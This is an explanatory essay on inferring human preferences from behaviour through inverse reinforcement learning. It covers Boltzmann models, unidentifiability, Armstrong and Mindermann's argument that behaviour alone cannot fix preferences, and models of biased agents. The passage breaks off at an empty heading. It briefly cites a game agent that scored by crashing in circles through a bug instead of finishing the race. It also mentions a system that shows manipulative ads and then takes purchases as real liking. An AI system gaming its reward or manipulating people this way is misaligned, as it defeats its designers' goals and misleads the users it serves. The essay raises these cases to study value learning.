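# Inferring human preferences from behaviour when people learn imperfectly and their learning may not carry over

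## How preferences are inferred from behaviour, and where it goes wrong

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for working out what someone wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a rule that gives each state or action a number, and a computer learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In IRL, the computer starts from a record of behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. In their survey of the field, Arora and Doshi (2018) describe the task as modelling another agent's preferences from its visible behaviour.

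The main reason to infer preferences from behaviour is that good reward functions are hard to write by hand. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention a boat-racing game in which a trained agent never finished the course, because it had found a bug that let it score highly by crashing round in circles. Learning the reward function from people might avoid some of these failures, and it already works at scale for narrow tasks. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a Google Maps project that used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Some AI safety researchers have the larger ambition of building AI systems that learn human values this way and act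 on them in situations nobody planned for.

People don't reliably do what serves their preferences. They act on limited knowledge and limited thought, and they bring habits from other situations. Their behaviour is therefore a distorted record of their preferences, and an observer (here, the algorithm that infers a person's reward function from their behaviour) needs some account of the distortion to interpret it.

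### Origins in economics

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed what became known as revealed preference, which infers a consumer's preferences from their purchases. Laffont (2018), in *Revelation of Preferences*, states that a rational consumer who picks one bundle of goods must like every cheaper bundle less, since they could have bought it and didn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the approach grew out of an attempt to give economics a purely behavioural foundation and do without inner preferences.

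One objection from that debate is very important for IRL: the same choice can fit many combinations of belief and desire. Someone choosing between two sweets may simply like one better, but someone choosing a degree course is acting on beliefs about where the course leads.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, brought the question of how to infer preferences from behaviour into machine learning. His *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998) first posed it as a problem about reward functions. Two years later, Andrew Ng and Russell published the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, but even then a large set of reward functions makes any given behaviour optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. As a rule of thumb, they preferred the reward function under which the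 observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

### Rewards, policies and planners

A commuter can take route A or route B from home to the office every morning. The formal description of her situation has six parts.

- A state is a situation she can be in, such as at home at eight o'clock or on a crowded platform.
- An action is something she can do there, such as taking A, taking B or waiting ten minutes.
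- The dynamics are the rules by which actions lead from one state to the next, with probabilities where chance comes in. Taking A at eight might get her to her desk by 8:35 on nine mornings out of ten and by 8:55 on the tenth.
- The reward function is the formal stand-in for her preferences. Suppose it gives minus one for every ten minutes of travel, and something further for having to stand.
- A policy says which action she takes in each state, or how likely each action is. Hers might be to take A on 73 percent of mornings and B on 27 percent.
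- The planner is the process, with all its errors, that turns her reward function into her policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann write the planner as a function p that turns a reward function R into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. A perfect planner would output the policy that collects the most reward on average over time. A real person's planner includes her forgetfulness, biases and mistaken beliefs.

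IRL amounts to inverting a planner. The observer sees π, or a sample of it, and usually knows the dynamics. It then assumes some p and looks for an R such that p(R) = π. In practice the answer is often a spread of probabilities instead of a single reward function. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the pitfalls of IRL, give the usual Bayesian version, in which the probability of a reward function after watching someone is proportional to its probability beforehand times the probability of each observed action if that reward function were the true one:

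P(R | observations) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

Those last factors depend on the assumed planner. The data don't supply this assumption, and the observer will still infer preferences even if it is wrong.

### The Boltzmann model

The most common assumed planner is a noisy one. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses better actions more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of each action's value times a constant, β (beta). For the commuter, writing V(A) and V(B) for the values of the two routes:

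P(A) = exp(β·V(A)) / [exp(β·V(A)) + exp(β·V(B))]

When β is zero she tosses a coin. As β grows she takes the better route more and more reliably. Dividing P(A) by P(B) and taking logarithms gives the formula the observer needs:

V(A) − V(B) = ln(P(A) / P(B)) / β

She chooses A 73 percent of the time and B 27 percent, so the logarithm is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. If β is 1, the observer infers that A is worth about one unit more than B, or ten minutes of travel on the scale above. If β is 2, the inferred gap is about 0.5, or five minutes. Her choices between these two routes determine only the product of β and the gap. To find the gap itself, the observer has to assume a value for β or get one from another source.

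Economists call the same formula the logit model, but many of them interpret it differently. In dynamic discrete choice, the branch of econometrics that Rawat and Rust compare with IRL, the person always picks her best option, and her behaviour only looks random because she knows things the analyst can't see. For example, she may take route B on some mornings because a friend is travelling that way. On the noisy-planner reading, if A really is the better route, the B mornings are small mistakes. Both readings give the same fitted numbers, but they disagree about whether an assistant that steered her onto A every morning would be correcting her mistakes or getting in her way.

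The formula handles occasional slips well but repeated errors poorly. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last. After six days of waiting, an observer that assumes her errors are random is very confident that she doesn't care about the task. An observer that allows that she may give too much weight to immediate discomfort, a familiar account of procrastination, never becomes confident that she doesn't care. Six delays would be strong evidence of indifference if each were an independent slip, but a procrastinator's delays all have the same cause.

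### Three sources of trouble

The commuter's 73 percent could have come from several quite different people.

Suppose she has just moved to the city and has taken A on eight of her first eleven mornings, or 73 percent. If B had signal failures on all three mornings she tried it, she may think B is much worse than it is. Or suppose an old engineering notice has convinced her that B is closed on 73 mornings out of every hundred, and she takes it on each of the other 27. She prefers B whenever she thinks it is open, but the Boltzmann observer infers that she prefers A. Steinhardt and Evans give a similar example in which someone walks to a café that has already shut, and an observer that assumes they have full knowledge infers that they wanted a walk.

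Such cases of incomplete learning, where more experience would change what the person does, are common. On 5 and 6 February 2014, a strike closed 171 of London's 270 Underground stations for at least part of the time. *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2015) used travel-card records to follow 18,113 regular commuters before and after the strike. Nearly 7,000 of them had made the same morning trip on all ten working days before it. When the Boltzmann model is fitted to ten identical choices out of ten, the fit keeps improving as the assumed gap in value between the chosen route and the alternatives grows, so the estimate has no upper limit. Yet a week after the strike, the share of these people using a different route was 5.4 percentage points higher among those who had changed route during it than among those who had not. The difference was 2.6 points when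 the researchers counted as affected only people whose own first or last station had shut, a measure that misses anyone who lost an interchange halfway.

Larcom and colleagues conclude that a significant fraction of commuters had not found their best route. They too infer preferences from choices, but from the later choices instead of the earlier ones. That seems reasonable here, because the old routes were open again and two days is a short time to form a new habit. But the follow-up was only a week, and some of the switchers may have gone back after that.

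Standard inverse reinforcement learning tends to assume that a person's policy stays the same throughout, as Giles and Chan (2020) point out in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*. Adding Boltzmann noise doesn't help much, because a fixed β implies that the person errs as often on the thousandth attempt as on the first. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) state that Boltzmann rationality is not a model of learning. They give the example of a film service user who samples many genres before settling on thrillers, so the early viewing record reflects exploration more than taste.

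Limited computation is a different problem, in which the commuter has the facts but doesn't work out what follows from them. She might be half asleep on 46 mornings out of 100 and take route A out of habit, then split the other 54 evenly because she finds the routes equally good. She would take A on 73 mornings (46 plus 27) despite having no preference. Steinhardt and Evans describe a computer user who keeps forgetting their passwords and having to reset them. An observer with no notion of forgetting might infer that the user likes resetting passwords. Another year of data wouldn't correct either mistaken inference, because neither person's behaviour is improving.

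The remaining problem is that people may apply what they learned in one setting to another where it doesn't hold. The London Tube map, for example, shows how stations connect but leaves out most of the geography. Larcom and colleagues cite an estimate that the correlation between distances on the map and real distances is only 0.22. Covent Garden and Leicester Square are 260 metres apart, yet many people pay for the twenty-second ride between them. A traveller who has learned from road maps that a longer line means a longer journey will misjudge such trips, even if the rule worked well before. The effect of the Tube strike was stronger where the map is more distorted. Larcom and colleagues attribute this to imperfect information in general, and the travel records can't show whether travellers misapplied a way of reading maps or simply didn't know the streets.

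Incomplete learning, limited computation and habits from elsewhere can occur together in real behaviour, but they are worth distinguishing because each requires different evidence. An observer can identify incomplete learning by waiting to see whether the behaviour changes. It needs an account of how people think to identify limited computation. It can recognise a habit from elsewhere only if it knows something about where the habit formed, which a record of London journeys doesn't contain.

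### Reward transfer and carry-over of learning

Reward transfer and carry-over of learning are easy to confuse. The observer's inferred reward function transfers if it still leads to good behaviour when the dynamics change. The person's learning carries over if they apply it in a new setting, whether or not it fits there.

Suppose a new train line opens. If an observer has correctly inferred from a commuter's past trips how much she minds crowding and how much she minds delay, it can recommend the right route on the changed network. This is reward transfer, and it can succeed even if she keeps walking to her old platform for a year out of habit. It can also fail even if she adapts perfectly to the new line. If all her long trips were crowded, the observer may have mistaken her dislike of crowds for a dislike of long trips, and would then send her on a short, packed train she hates.

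The best-known early test of reward transfer comes from economics. Daniel McFadden, who developed the logit model for travel choices, recounts in ACCESS Magazine how his team surveyed San Francisco Bay Area travellers before the BART rail system opened and used the preferences they inferred to forecast demand for it. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15 percent of work trips. McFadden's was 6.3 percent, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2 percent. He adds that the team was partly "right for the wrong reasons", having overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would stay on the buses. The overall forecast was accurate even though some of the predictions behind it were wrong, and an observer meant to advise individuals would need those predictions to be right.

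Carry-over can also distort the evidence for the next round of inference. To an observer, a driver who never considers the new train looks the same as one who tried it and disliked it.

### Kinds of ambiguity

More than one reward function can fit a person's behaviour, even with unlimited data. Researchers call a reward function identifiable if enough data would determine it, apart from differences that don't matter for the purpose. When a reward function isn't identifiable, how serious the problem is depends on its cause.

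Some of the ambiguity is only a matter of units. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, never changes what an optimal agent does. Four states worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 are the same preferences as four states worth 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, just as a price is the same in dollars or cents. They put one odd case alongside this. A reward function that gives zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits any record of an optimal agent whatsoever. (The Boltzmann model does rule it out for the commuter, since someone indifferent between the routes would take each half the time.)

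Behaviour in a single environment can also hide real differences in preference. Amin and Singh illustrate this with a maze in which an agent always takes a shortest path to a place x. The agent may find only x rewarding, or it may also find another place, y, mildly rewarding and go through it whenever a shortest path to x allows. Rearranging the walls can distinguish these explanations. In one rearranged maze, the agent goes to y when x is at least eleven steps away and y is at most four. Observing more environments helps here, but it still leaves some changes to the rewards undetected, including a family called potential shaping.

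Armstrong and Mindermann add another source of ambiguity, the person's own errors. The commuter may take A because she likes it and chooses well, or because she likes B and chooses badly. Watching her in more places may not settle which is true, since a suitable planner can connect any reward function to any policy. They argue that an observer also needs a normative assumption about what counts as a preference and what counts as a mistake, and that observation alone can't supply it.

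Researchers disagree about how much of the distortion they can undo. Armstrong and Mindermann's result supports the view that behaviour alone cannot reveal what people want. Others reply that people's limits are regular enough to model, that changes in a learner's behaviour reveal their preferences, or that observing the same person in several environments is enough to identify those preferences. Another group would rather collect better evidence than build a better model of the person. A more radical doubt is whether people have fixed preferences at all. Much of the disagreement depends on how much harm a slightly wrong model of the person does, and on whether what people have learned in one setting carries over to the next.

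## The view that behaviour alone cannot reveal what people want

An observer with unlimited data would know the commuter's whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never come up. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer that perfectly knows a person's policy and the environment, so it can predict every action and has nothing more to learn by watching. They argue that it still can't tell what the person wants, even if it prefers the simplest explanation, which is the usual remedy when many theories fit the same data.

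### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Their Theorem 1 is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs that policy. Such a planner produces the observed behaviour under any reward function, so the commuter's record is compatible with her loving route A, hating it, or caring only about something unrelated to the route.

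The theorem also shows that any planner that can produce the observed policy does so under some reward function. Behaviour therefore rules out only the planners that could never have produced that policy.

More data doesn't help a Bayesian observer. To work out how probable a policy π is under a reward function R, it has to average over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p), summed over all planners p

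The observer must supply P(p), the probability they assign to each planner before seeing any behaviour. If two planner-reward pairs output the same policy, they give every action the same probability, so observing more behaviour does not change the relative odds of the two pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann treat this as an instance of David Hume's point that facts about what is never imply what ought to be without a further assumption.

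They measure the possible damage by regret, the value lost by not acting in the best way. They use a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for agents with a corrupted reward signal. Whatever policy an assistant follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

To see why, let D be that largest regret, and suppose a policy W has this regret under the reward function R. The best policy under R is then worth D more than W. If the assistant's policy is worth at least D/2 less than the best one, its regret under R is at least D/2. Otherwise, it is worth at least D/2 more than W. Reversing the sign of every reward then makes W better than the assistant's policy by at least D/2, so the assistant has at least that much regret under the reversed reward function, which the person's behaviour does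 not rule out.

Suppose rewards run from −1 to 1 and the assistant has to pick a route for the commuter. Always picking A risks the largest possible regret, 2, because A might be worth −1 and B might be worth 1. Tossing a coin limits the expected regret to 1, and no other method can guarantee less. An assistant that assumes nothing about her planner therefore can't guarantee a better result than a coin toss, even after studying her for years. This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't show how likely the bad reward function is.

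### The degenerate explanations

The rival explanations are easier to compare in a toy case with two states, a dry morning and a wet one. The commuter takes route A, which includes a walk outdoors, when it's dry and route B when it's wet. Her choice has no effect on the next day's weather.

A sensible friend might say that A is better for her in either weather, but that she exaggerates how miserable the walk will be in the rain. Suppose A is worth 0.6 and B 0.2 on dry mornings, and A is worth 0.4 and B 0.3 on wet ones. Her planner wrongly subtracts 0.2 from A's value when it rains, then picks the option with the higher value. It therefore picks A on dry mornings and B on wet ones, which matches her behaviour exactly.

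Armstrong and Mindermann describe three other planner-reward pairs that fit any policy whatsoever. They call these pairs degenerate.

- An indifferent planner comes with a reward function of zero. She wants nothing, and her planner outputs this policy regardless.
- A greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward function gives 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else. She wants exactly what she does and never makes a mistake.
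- An anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function gives −1 to whatever she does. She hates everything she does and is always wrong.

They also show how to turn any explanation into its opposite, by flipping the sign of every reward and having the planner flip the signs back before it proceeds as usual. In the reversed version of the friend's explanation, the commuter's preferences are the opposite of those the friend attributes to her.

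| Explanation | Dry: worth of A, B | Wet: worth of A, B | What she does (dry, wet) | What would be best for her (dry, wet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The friend's | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.3 | A, B | A, A |
| Indifferent, zero reward | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | A, B | No difference |
| Greedy | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | A, B | A, B |
| Anti-greedy | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | A, B | B, A |
| The friend's, negated | −0.6, −0.2 | −0.4, −0.3 | A, B | B, B |

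All five predict her behaviour perfectly, but depending on which one it used, an assistant could give any possible combination of advice about which route to take in which weather.

### Why simplicity doesn't exclude them

Most of these planners are absurd, and scientists routinely dismiss absurd theories in favour of simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore test the most general version they know of this preference for simplicity. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. A simplicity prior gives shorter programs more probability, typically halving it for each extra bit.

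The simplest compatible planner-reward pair, sensible or not, is the one with the shortest program. With an added instruction to run the planner on the reward function, that program outputs the person's policy. A few more instructions then build the indifferent planner, which ignores its input and returns this policy, and a reward function of zero. The greedy pair is just as easy to build, because its reward function only has to check whether an action is the one the policy picks. The program for each degenerate pair is therefore at most a fixed number of bits, c, longer than the program for the simplest pair. Since c covers only a few short instructions, it is tiny compared with the length of the program needed to specify a real person's policy.

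Negating an explanation takes only two minus signs, so the friend's account and its opposite also lie within c bits of each other. They can still differ in probability, since a gap of ten bits means odds of about a thousand to one if each extra bit halves the probability. But finding a maximum takes about as much code as finding a minimum, so which account is shorter depends on details of the programming language, and the argument gives no reason to expect the correct one to be shorter.

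The obvious weak point is the choice of language, since complexity is always relative to one. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that somebody could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the single symbol 0 and everything else is extremely long. They restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, meaning those in which the conversions above take at most c bits. This definition supplies most of what the proof needs, which makes the proof easy, perhaps suspiciously so. Still, the conversions are short in any ordinary programming language, and someone would need to know the right answer already to design a language that makes it short.

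Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. One option is a prior that also penalises running time. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the indifferent planner avoids this penalty because it runs the policy only once. The greedy pair is slower, since it runs the policy ten times to choose among ten routes, but they sketch a proof that it and the anti-greedy pair also avoid the penalty if the planner can read the reward function's source code and take a shortcut. Another suggestion is to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would probably admit hybrids, such as a commuter who is indifferent on dry mornings and greedy on wet ones.

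### The unproved step

Everything so far is proved, given the definition of a reasonable language, but the simplest compatible pair might still be the sensible one. A simplicity prior would then favour it, though only slightly, because the degenerate pairs are at most a few instructions longer.

To close the loophole, Armstrong and Mindermann need the sensible explanation to be well above the minimum complexity. They state this as Conjecture 9 and argue for it informally. Proving it would require a formal definition of "sensible", and they think such a definition would probably solve the whole problem by itself.

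One argument for this view is that human error is intricate. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation of someone's behaviour has to include how large such effects are, and why this one seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Proponents add that people have thought about rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to separate preferences from mistakes.

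Neither point is decisive. The intricacy of human error shows that the sensible explanation is complex, but human behaviour is complex too, and the argument depends on how much more complex the explanation is than the behaviour. If the brain contains something like a set of preferences and some machinery that pursues them badly, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might include both. The degenerate pairs contain that behaviour, so they would then have to include the preferences and the machinery as well. The long search for a recipe has not produced one, but nobody has written a short, complete program for human behaviour either.

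Their evidence about disagreement is stronger. American and Indian participants in a 1984 study gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people in 1974 about the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, the participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If two people can agree about everything the commuter would do and still disagree about which of her choices are mistakes, her policy doesn't determine which ones are, and specifying them takes extra bits. This makes Conjecture 9 seem likely, but it remains the least secure part of the argument.

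### Ordinary cases

A poker game in another appendix to the paper may seem more plausible than the anti-greedy commuter. Alice holds two kings, and a king and two tens among the shared cards give her a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice can call or fold, and she calls. Her choice is consistent with two reward functions that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want money and expect to win, based on the odds of the cards. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and expect to lose, based on his confidence.

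Alice's behaviour in other situations would normally reveal what she wants. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, a 2018 essay, Armstrong accepts that we could watch how she responds to Bob's flirting, or what she does after glimpsing his cards. But by the theorem, there is also a possible agent who wants Bob yet acts like a money-lover in every situation. We dismiss this agent because it doesn't fit our idea of a human being, which is an assumption we started with. The poker hand alone therefore supports only a modest claim about single situations. The general result requires admitting agents that nobody would recognise as people.

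Steinhardt and Evans give an example that is harder to dismiss because it involves an ordinary person. Bob, a long-term smoker, would keep smoking even if a treatment existed that worked for everybody, perhaps because he is in denial about the health risks or thinks he would relapse anyway. The theory that he values smoking correctly predicts his behaviour across a wide range of counterfactual situations, but an assistant that adopted it might offer him cigarettes. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that standard IRL would miss people's true values even with data from an infinite series of randomly chosen scenarios.

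One could reply that Bob does value smoking. That position is coherent, and nothing else he does would refute it. People who reject it rely on what they know about addiction and on a view about which motives count. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) extends the point to revealed preferences in general, which mix a person's values with addiction, impulse and social pressure. Some welfare economists exclude choices made under conditions such as addiction, and other writers propose "laundered" preferences with the biases removed. *Full-Stack Alignment* argues that deciding what to remove always depends on "external normative judgments".

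Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion in 2015 by a different route. In what he called the "easy goal inference problem", an observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considered the problem wide open, even for a simple person in a toy universe.

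Christiano argues that a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a machine imitate that person, mistakes included, as an assistant would if it adopted the greedy explanation of the commuter. In most of machine learning, a more accurate model is a better one, but to do better than the person, the machine must discard parts of the behaviour, and predictive accuracy gives no guidance on which parts. He therefore calls the model of human error "the main affair", and doubts that writing one down is any easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour.

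Christiano accepts that the method works in narrow domains, where people are roughly rational and a simple error model is roughly right. His example is driving from one place to another, which fits the success of the Google Maps project. He doubts that the method works for tasks like designing a city or running a company. He also suspects that cognitive science may show that the question wasn't well defined, rather than answer it.

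### Normative assumptions

People infer each other's preferences all the time and often agree about them. The theorem applies to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some normative assumptions. Formally, a normative assumption is anything that favours one planner-reward pair over another when both produce the same policy. In *Normative assumptions*, an October 2017 essay, Armstrong describes it as an adjustment to the prior. Because no observation could confirm it, he treats it as part of the definition of a person's reward function.

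The essay considers one candidate assumption, that people's expressions of regret are accurate. In its example, a person has an equal chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone, and says they are happy if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the phone. The theorem treats these remarks as just more actions, so by themselves they reveal nothing about what the person wants. If the observer also assumes that the expressions of regret are accurate, they can conclude that the person prefers the sword.

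An observer still can't conclude that the person is rational. A fully anti-rational person might want the sword, want to lie about it, and botch the lie. But if the person also acts to improve their chances of getting the sword, the anti-rational explanation needs a planner that works well for getting swords and backwards for discussing them. That planner is more complicated, so favouring simpler explanations begins to help. However, people also say they are happy with a present because a relative is watching. The observer would therefore need a complicated account of when regret is sincere, and Armstrong admits that this undoes much of the gain.

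A second *Normative assumptions* essay, from November 2017, looks at why people regard anchoring as a bias. Suppose a buyer offers more after hearing a high but irrelevant number. Suppose the buyer also offers more when the seller pays a compliment instead of an insult, either in private or while the exchange is being broadcast to the public. Armstrong would call the response to the number a bias and the response to the public compliment perfectly rational, with the private compliment somewhere in between. The buyer's behaviour is the same in each case, so the different judgements come from our view of which circumstances ought to matter to people.

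A commenter on the essay extended this argument. Economists often demonstrate irrationality with a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but leave the person steadily poorer. But someone might enjoy making those trades, in which case the lost money is the price of the entertainment. To call the trades a mistake, we have to assume that people don't care about that kind of enjoyment.

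Asking people what they want runs into the same difficulty. People lie and misjudge themselves, so an observer would need to know which statements to trust. A database of statements marked true or false would only contain other people's answers. Armstrong thinks such answers are still worth using, but he would prefer to teach the machine to recognise important emotions, and the stories people tell about themselves, before it interprets what they say.

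#### Looking inside the head

Theorem 1 concerns policies, so information about how a person arrives at their actions might get round it. In the poker example, the two Alices would run different programs. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. An observer that could read the programs could tell them apart, as long as the variables labelled "cards" and "Bob's behaviour" mean what their names suggest, but brains have no such labels.

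An earlier essay by Armstrong, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, describes a machine whose wants are unclear even though its entire program is known. The machine presses button 0 until an outsider presses a button marked X, and then it presses button 1. Each further press of X makes it switch again. The machine may want to press button 0, in which case X is a kind of coercive brain surgery. It may want to press button 1, in which case X frees it from tiresome social obligations. Or X may change which button it enjoys. The program is the same on all three readings. Armstrong and Mindermann point to a real version of the problem, in which a system shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the products.

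In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong calls value learning "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". He plans to extract the assumptions people already use to interpret each other and apply them to anyone. A commenter objected that these assumptions are just as hard to identify as the preferences themselves. Armstrong agreed that extracting them was no easier, but didn't accept that either task was insoluble.

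When asked for a definition, Armstrong proposed that people build mental models of situations and mark some outcomes in them as better or worse. Each marked model is a "proto-preference", and the observer must find and combine these. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* summarises a later version, in which an algorithm sorts such partial preferences into levels, works down from the highest, and eventually produces a single utility function.

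The same commenter raised several problems with the definition. If the commuter imagines what her brother would want, she has a mental model with his preferences marked on it, and the observer has to know not to count them as hers. If she misunderstands engineering, an AI that copies her models will copy the misunderstanding. Neuroscientists also can't yet extract such models, and the commenter expected most of them to say they wouldn't manage it within ten years. Even so, the commenter was more optimistic about this approach to value learning than about any other.

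### How much has to be assumed

Armstrong and Mindermann hope that minimal assumptions about the planner and the reward function would let an observer infer the rest from enough data, perhaps by starting from the Boltzmann model and adjusting the planner to fit. They are less keen on treating biases as sensible responses to ancestral environments, because that would require human goals to be roughly the same as evolution's.

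In a later talk, Armstrong guessed that the first 2 percent of the work might be the hardest and the other 98 percent easy. Psychologists have already published a vast amount about which behaviours are biases, and a machine with enough basic assumptions could start to use it. Daniel Filan, questioning him, suggested that the difficulty came from too thin a notion of preference, which covered anything in the head that affects decisions. Armstrong agreed that a richer notion was necessary. He thought the loose structure he had tried so far ruled out huge numbers of possibilities but still left far too many. Nobody in the exchange offered evidence for how many assumptions would be enough, so the 2 percent figure is unsupported.

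More recent mathematical work shows more clearly what an observer can infer under particular assumptions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) assumes that a person maximises utility but needs effort to gather information, and so pays only as much attention as is worthwhile. It derives a set of linear inequalities that have a solution exactly when the person's choices across several environments are consistent with this assumption. If there is no solution, the assumption is wrong; otherwise, the observer gets a range of possible utilities and attention costs. The assumption can therefore fail a test, which is an advantage over the indifferent planner. Passing the test doesn't confirm it, because someone with a negated planner and negated preferences would make the same choices.

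How much an observer can infer also depends on the strength of its assumption. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that if an observer assumes only that a person's average regret shrinks towards zero as they learn, it can in general infer which action they prefer in each state, but nothing else about their preferences. It learns that the commuter prefers A, but not whether B is nearly as good or much worse. Assuming Boltzmann rationality puts a limit on the error in the whole inferred reward function. The weaker assumption is still enough to exclude the anti-greedy commuter, who never improves.

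Another response is for the observer to stay uncertain about the reward function instead of settling on one. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) grants that this avoids fixing a target in advance, but objects that behaviour is still incomplete evidence of what people intend or value. The formula for P(π | R) supports this objection, since an uncertain observer also needs a prior over planners. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises AI researchers for largely assuming that behaviour reveals values, without considering alternatives.

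Economists make such assumptions openly, and an example from Rawat and Rust shows where they matter. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. Researchers assumed that Danish drivers were choosing rationally and inferred their preferences from how they bought, kept and traded cars under that tax. They then calculated that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would raise more revenue, cut carbon dioxide emissions and make most citizens better off. Denmark could test the predictions about revenue and emissions by changing the taxes, but the claim that people would be better off depends on their purchases serving their preferences. Someone who thinks that drivers overrate new cars could accept every sales forecast and still reject that claim.

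## The view that people's limits can be modelled

Many researchers accept that an observer needs assumptions about the planner, and think psychology can supply good ones. People put off dull tasks, misjudge how objects move and stop searching too soon, and experimenters can measure how often and by how much. An observer with these regularities built into its model of the planner can allow for them when it infers preferences from behaviour.

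### Inferring preferences, beliefs and biases together

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) presents an early model of this kind. It infers a person's preferences from the route they take across a grid of streets to find lunch. The person can choose a vegetarian café, a noodle shop or either of two branches of a donut shop, one near the start and one on the short route to the café.

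The person can go wrong in two ways. She may have false beliefs, such as thinking that the noodle shop is open when it has closed. She may also discount the future hyperbolically, which means dividing the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures her impatience. Someone like this may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, but switch to the $100 once she can have it immediately and would have to wait a day for the $110. With k at 1 and delays in days, she values the $110 at about 3.4 and the $100 at about 3.2 at first, but at 55 and 100 thirty days later.

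How she responds depends on whether she expects her preferences to flip. Evans and colleagues call a person naive if she assumes that her later self will share her present preferences, and sophisticated if she correctly predicts the flip.

In a made-up example, a donut is worth 10, lunch at the café is worth 28, and k is 1. The nearer donut shop is two steps away, the second is three, and the café is two steps past the second shop. At the start, lunch has a discounted value of 28/6, or about 4.7, and a donut from the nearer shop 10/3, or about 3.3, so the naive walker sets off for the café. At the door of the second shop, a donut is worth 10 and lunch only 28/3, or about 9.3, so she goes in. The sophisticated walker foresees this and takes a seven-step route to the café that avoids the shop, because lunch is then worth 28/8, or 3.5, still more than the 3.3 for the nearer donut.

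A Boltzmann observer can explain the naive walk only as a large random slip. If she wanted a donut, the nearer shop was the better choice, and if she wanted the café, she had no reason to stop. Evans and colleagues instead have their observer consider her preferences, beliefs and biases together:

1. It lists many possible people. Each is a combination of values for the eating places, beliefs about which are open, an impatience k, a type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated) and an amount of Boltzmann noise.
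2. It spreads the prior probability evenly over a fixed range for each of these.
3. For each possible person, it runs the planner forwards, calculates the probability of the walk it saw and uses this to update the prior.
4. To answer a single question, such as whether she prefers the café to donuts, it adds up the probabilities of all the possible people for whom the answer is yes.

With the numbers above and hardly any noise, the naive explanation fits her behaviour only if the café is worth between 20 and 30. Below 20 she would have gone to the nearer donut shop, and above 30 she would have walked past the second one. The observer therefore learns that she prefers the café, and roughly by how much.

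The narrow range also counts against the explanation that she is naive, since few possible naive walkers would have taken this walk. She may prefer the second branch or not know about the first. Those explanations fit a wider range of values, so they are more probable if the observer knows nothing else about her.

In one test, the observer saw a person eat at the donut shop twice and reach the café once, by the long route. It gave a 59 percent probability that she preferred the café. An observer that did not allow for hyperbolic discounting inferred that she preferred donuts, as a simple count of her choices would suggest.

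Evans and colleagues asked people to interpret the same walks. A group of 120 people who had already seen the walker choose the café on other days rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation. Without that background, 71 people wrote their own explanations, and false beliefs and plain preferences came ahead of temptation, as they did for the observer. After seeing the three lunches, 54 percent of 50 people thought the walker preferred the café, which is close to the observer's 59 percent but also close to an even split.

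More fundamentally, the comparison can't show whether the inferred preferences were correct, because the walkers were drawings on a grid and had no preferences. Agreement with onlookers shows that the observer shares people's normative assumptions, which is what Armstrong hoped to extract, but the observer and the onlookers could be wrong in the same way. Evans and colleagues listed finding a better standard as one of their two priorities for further work.

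### False beliefs about how things work

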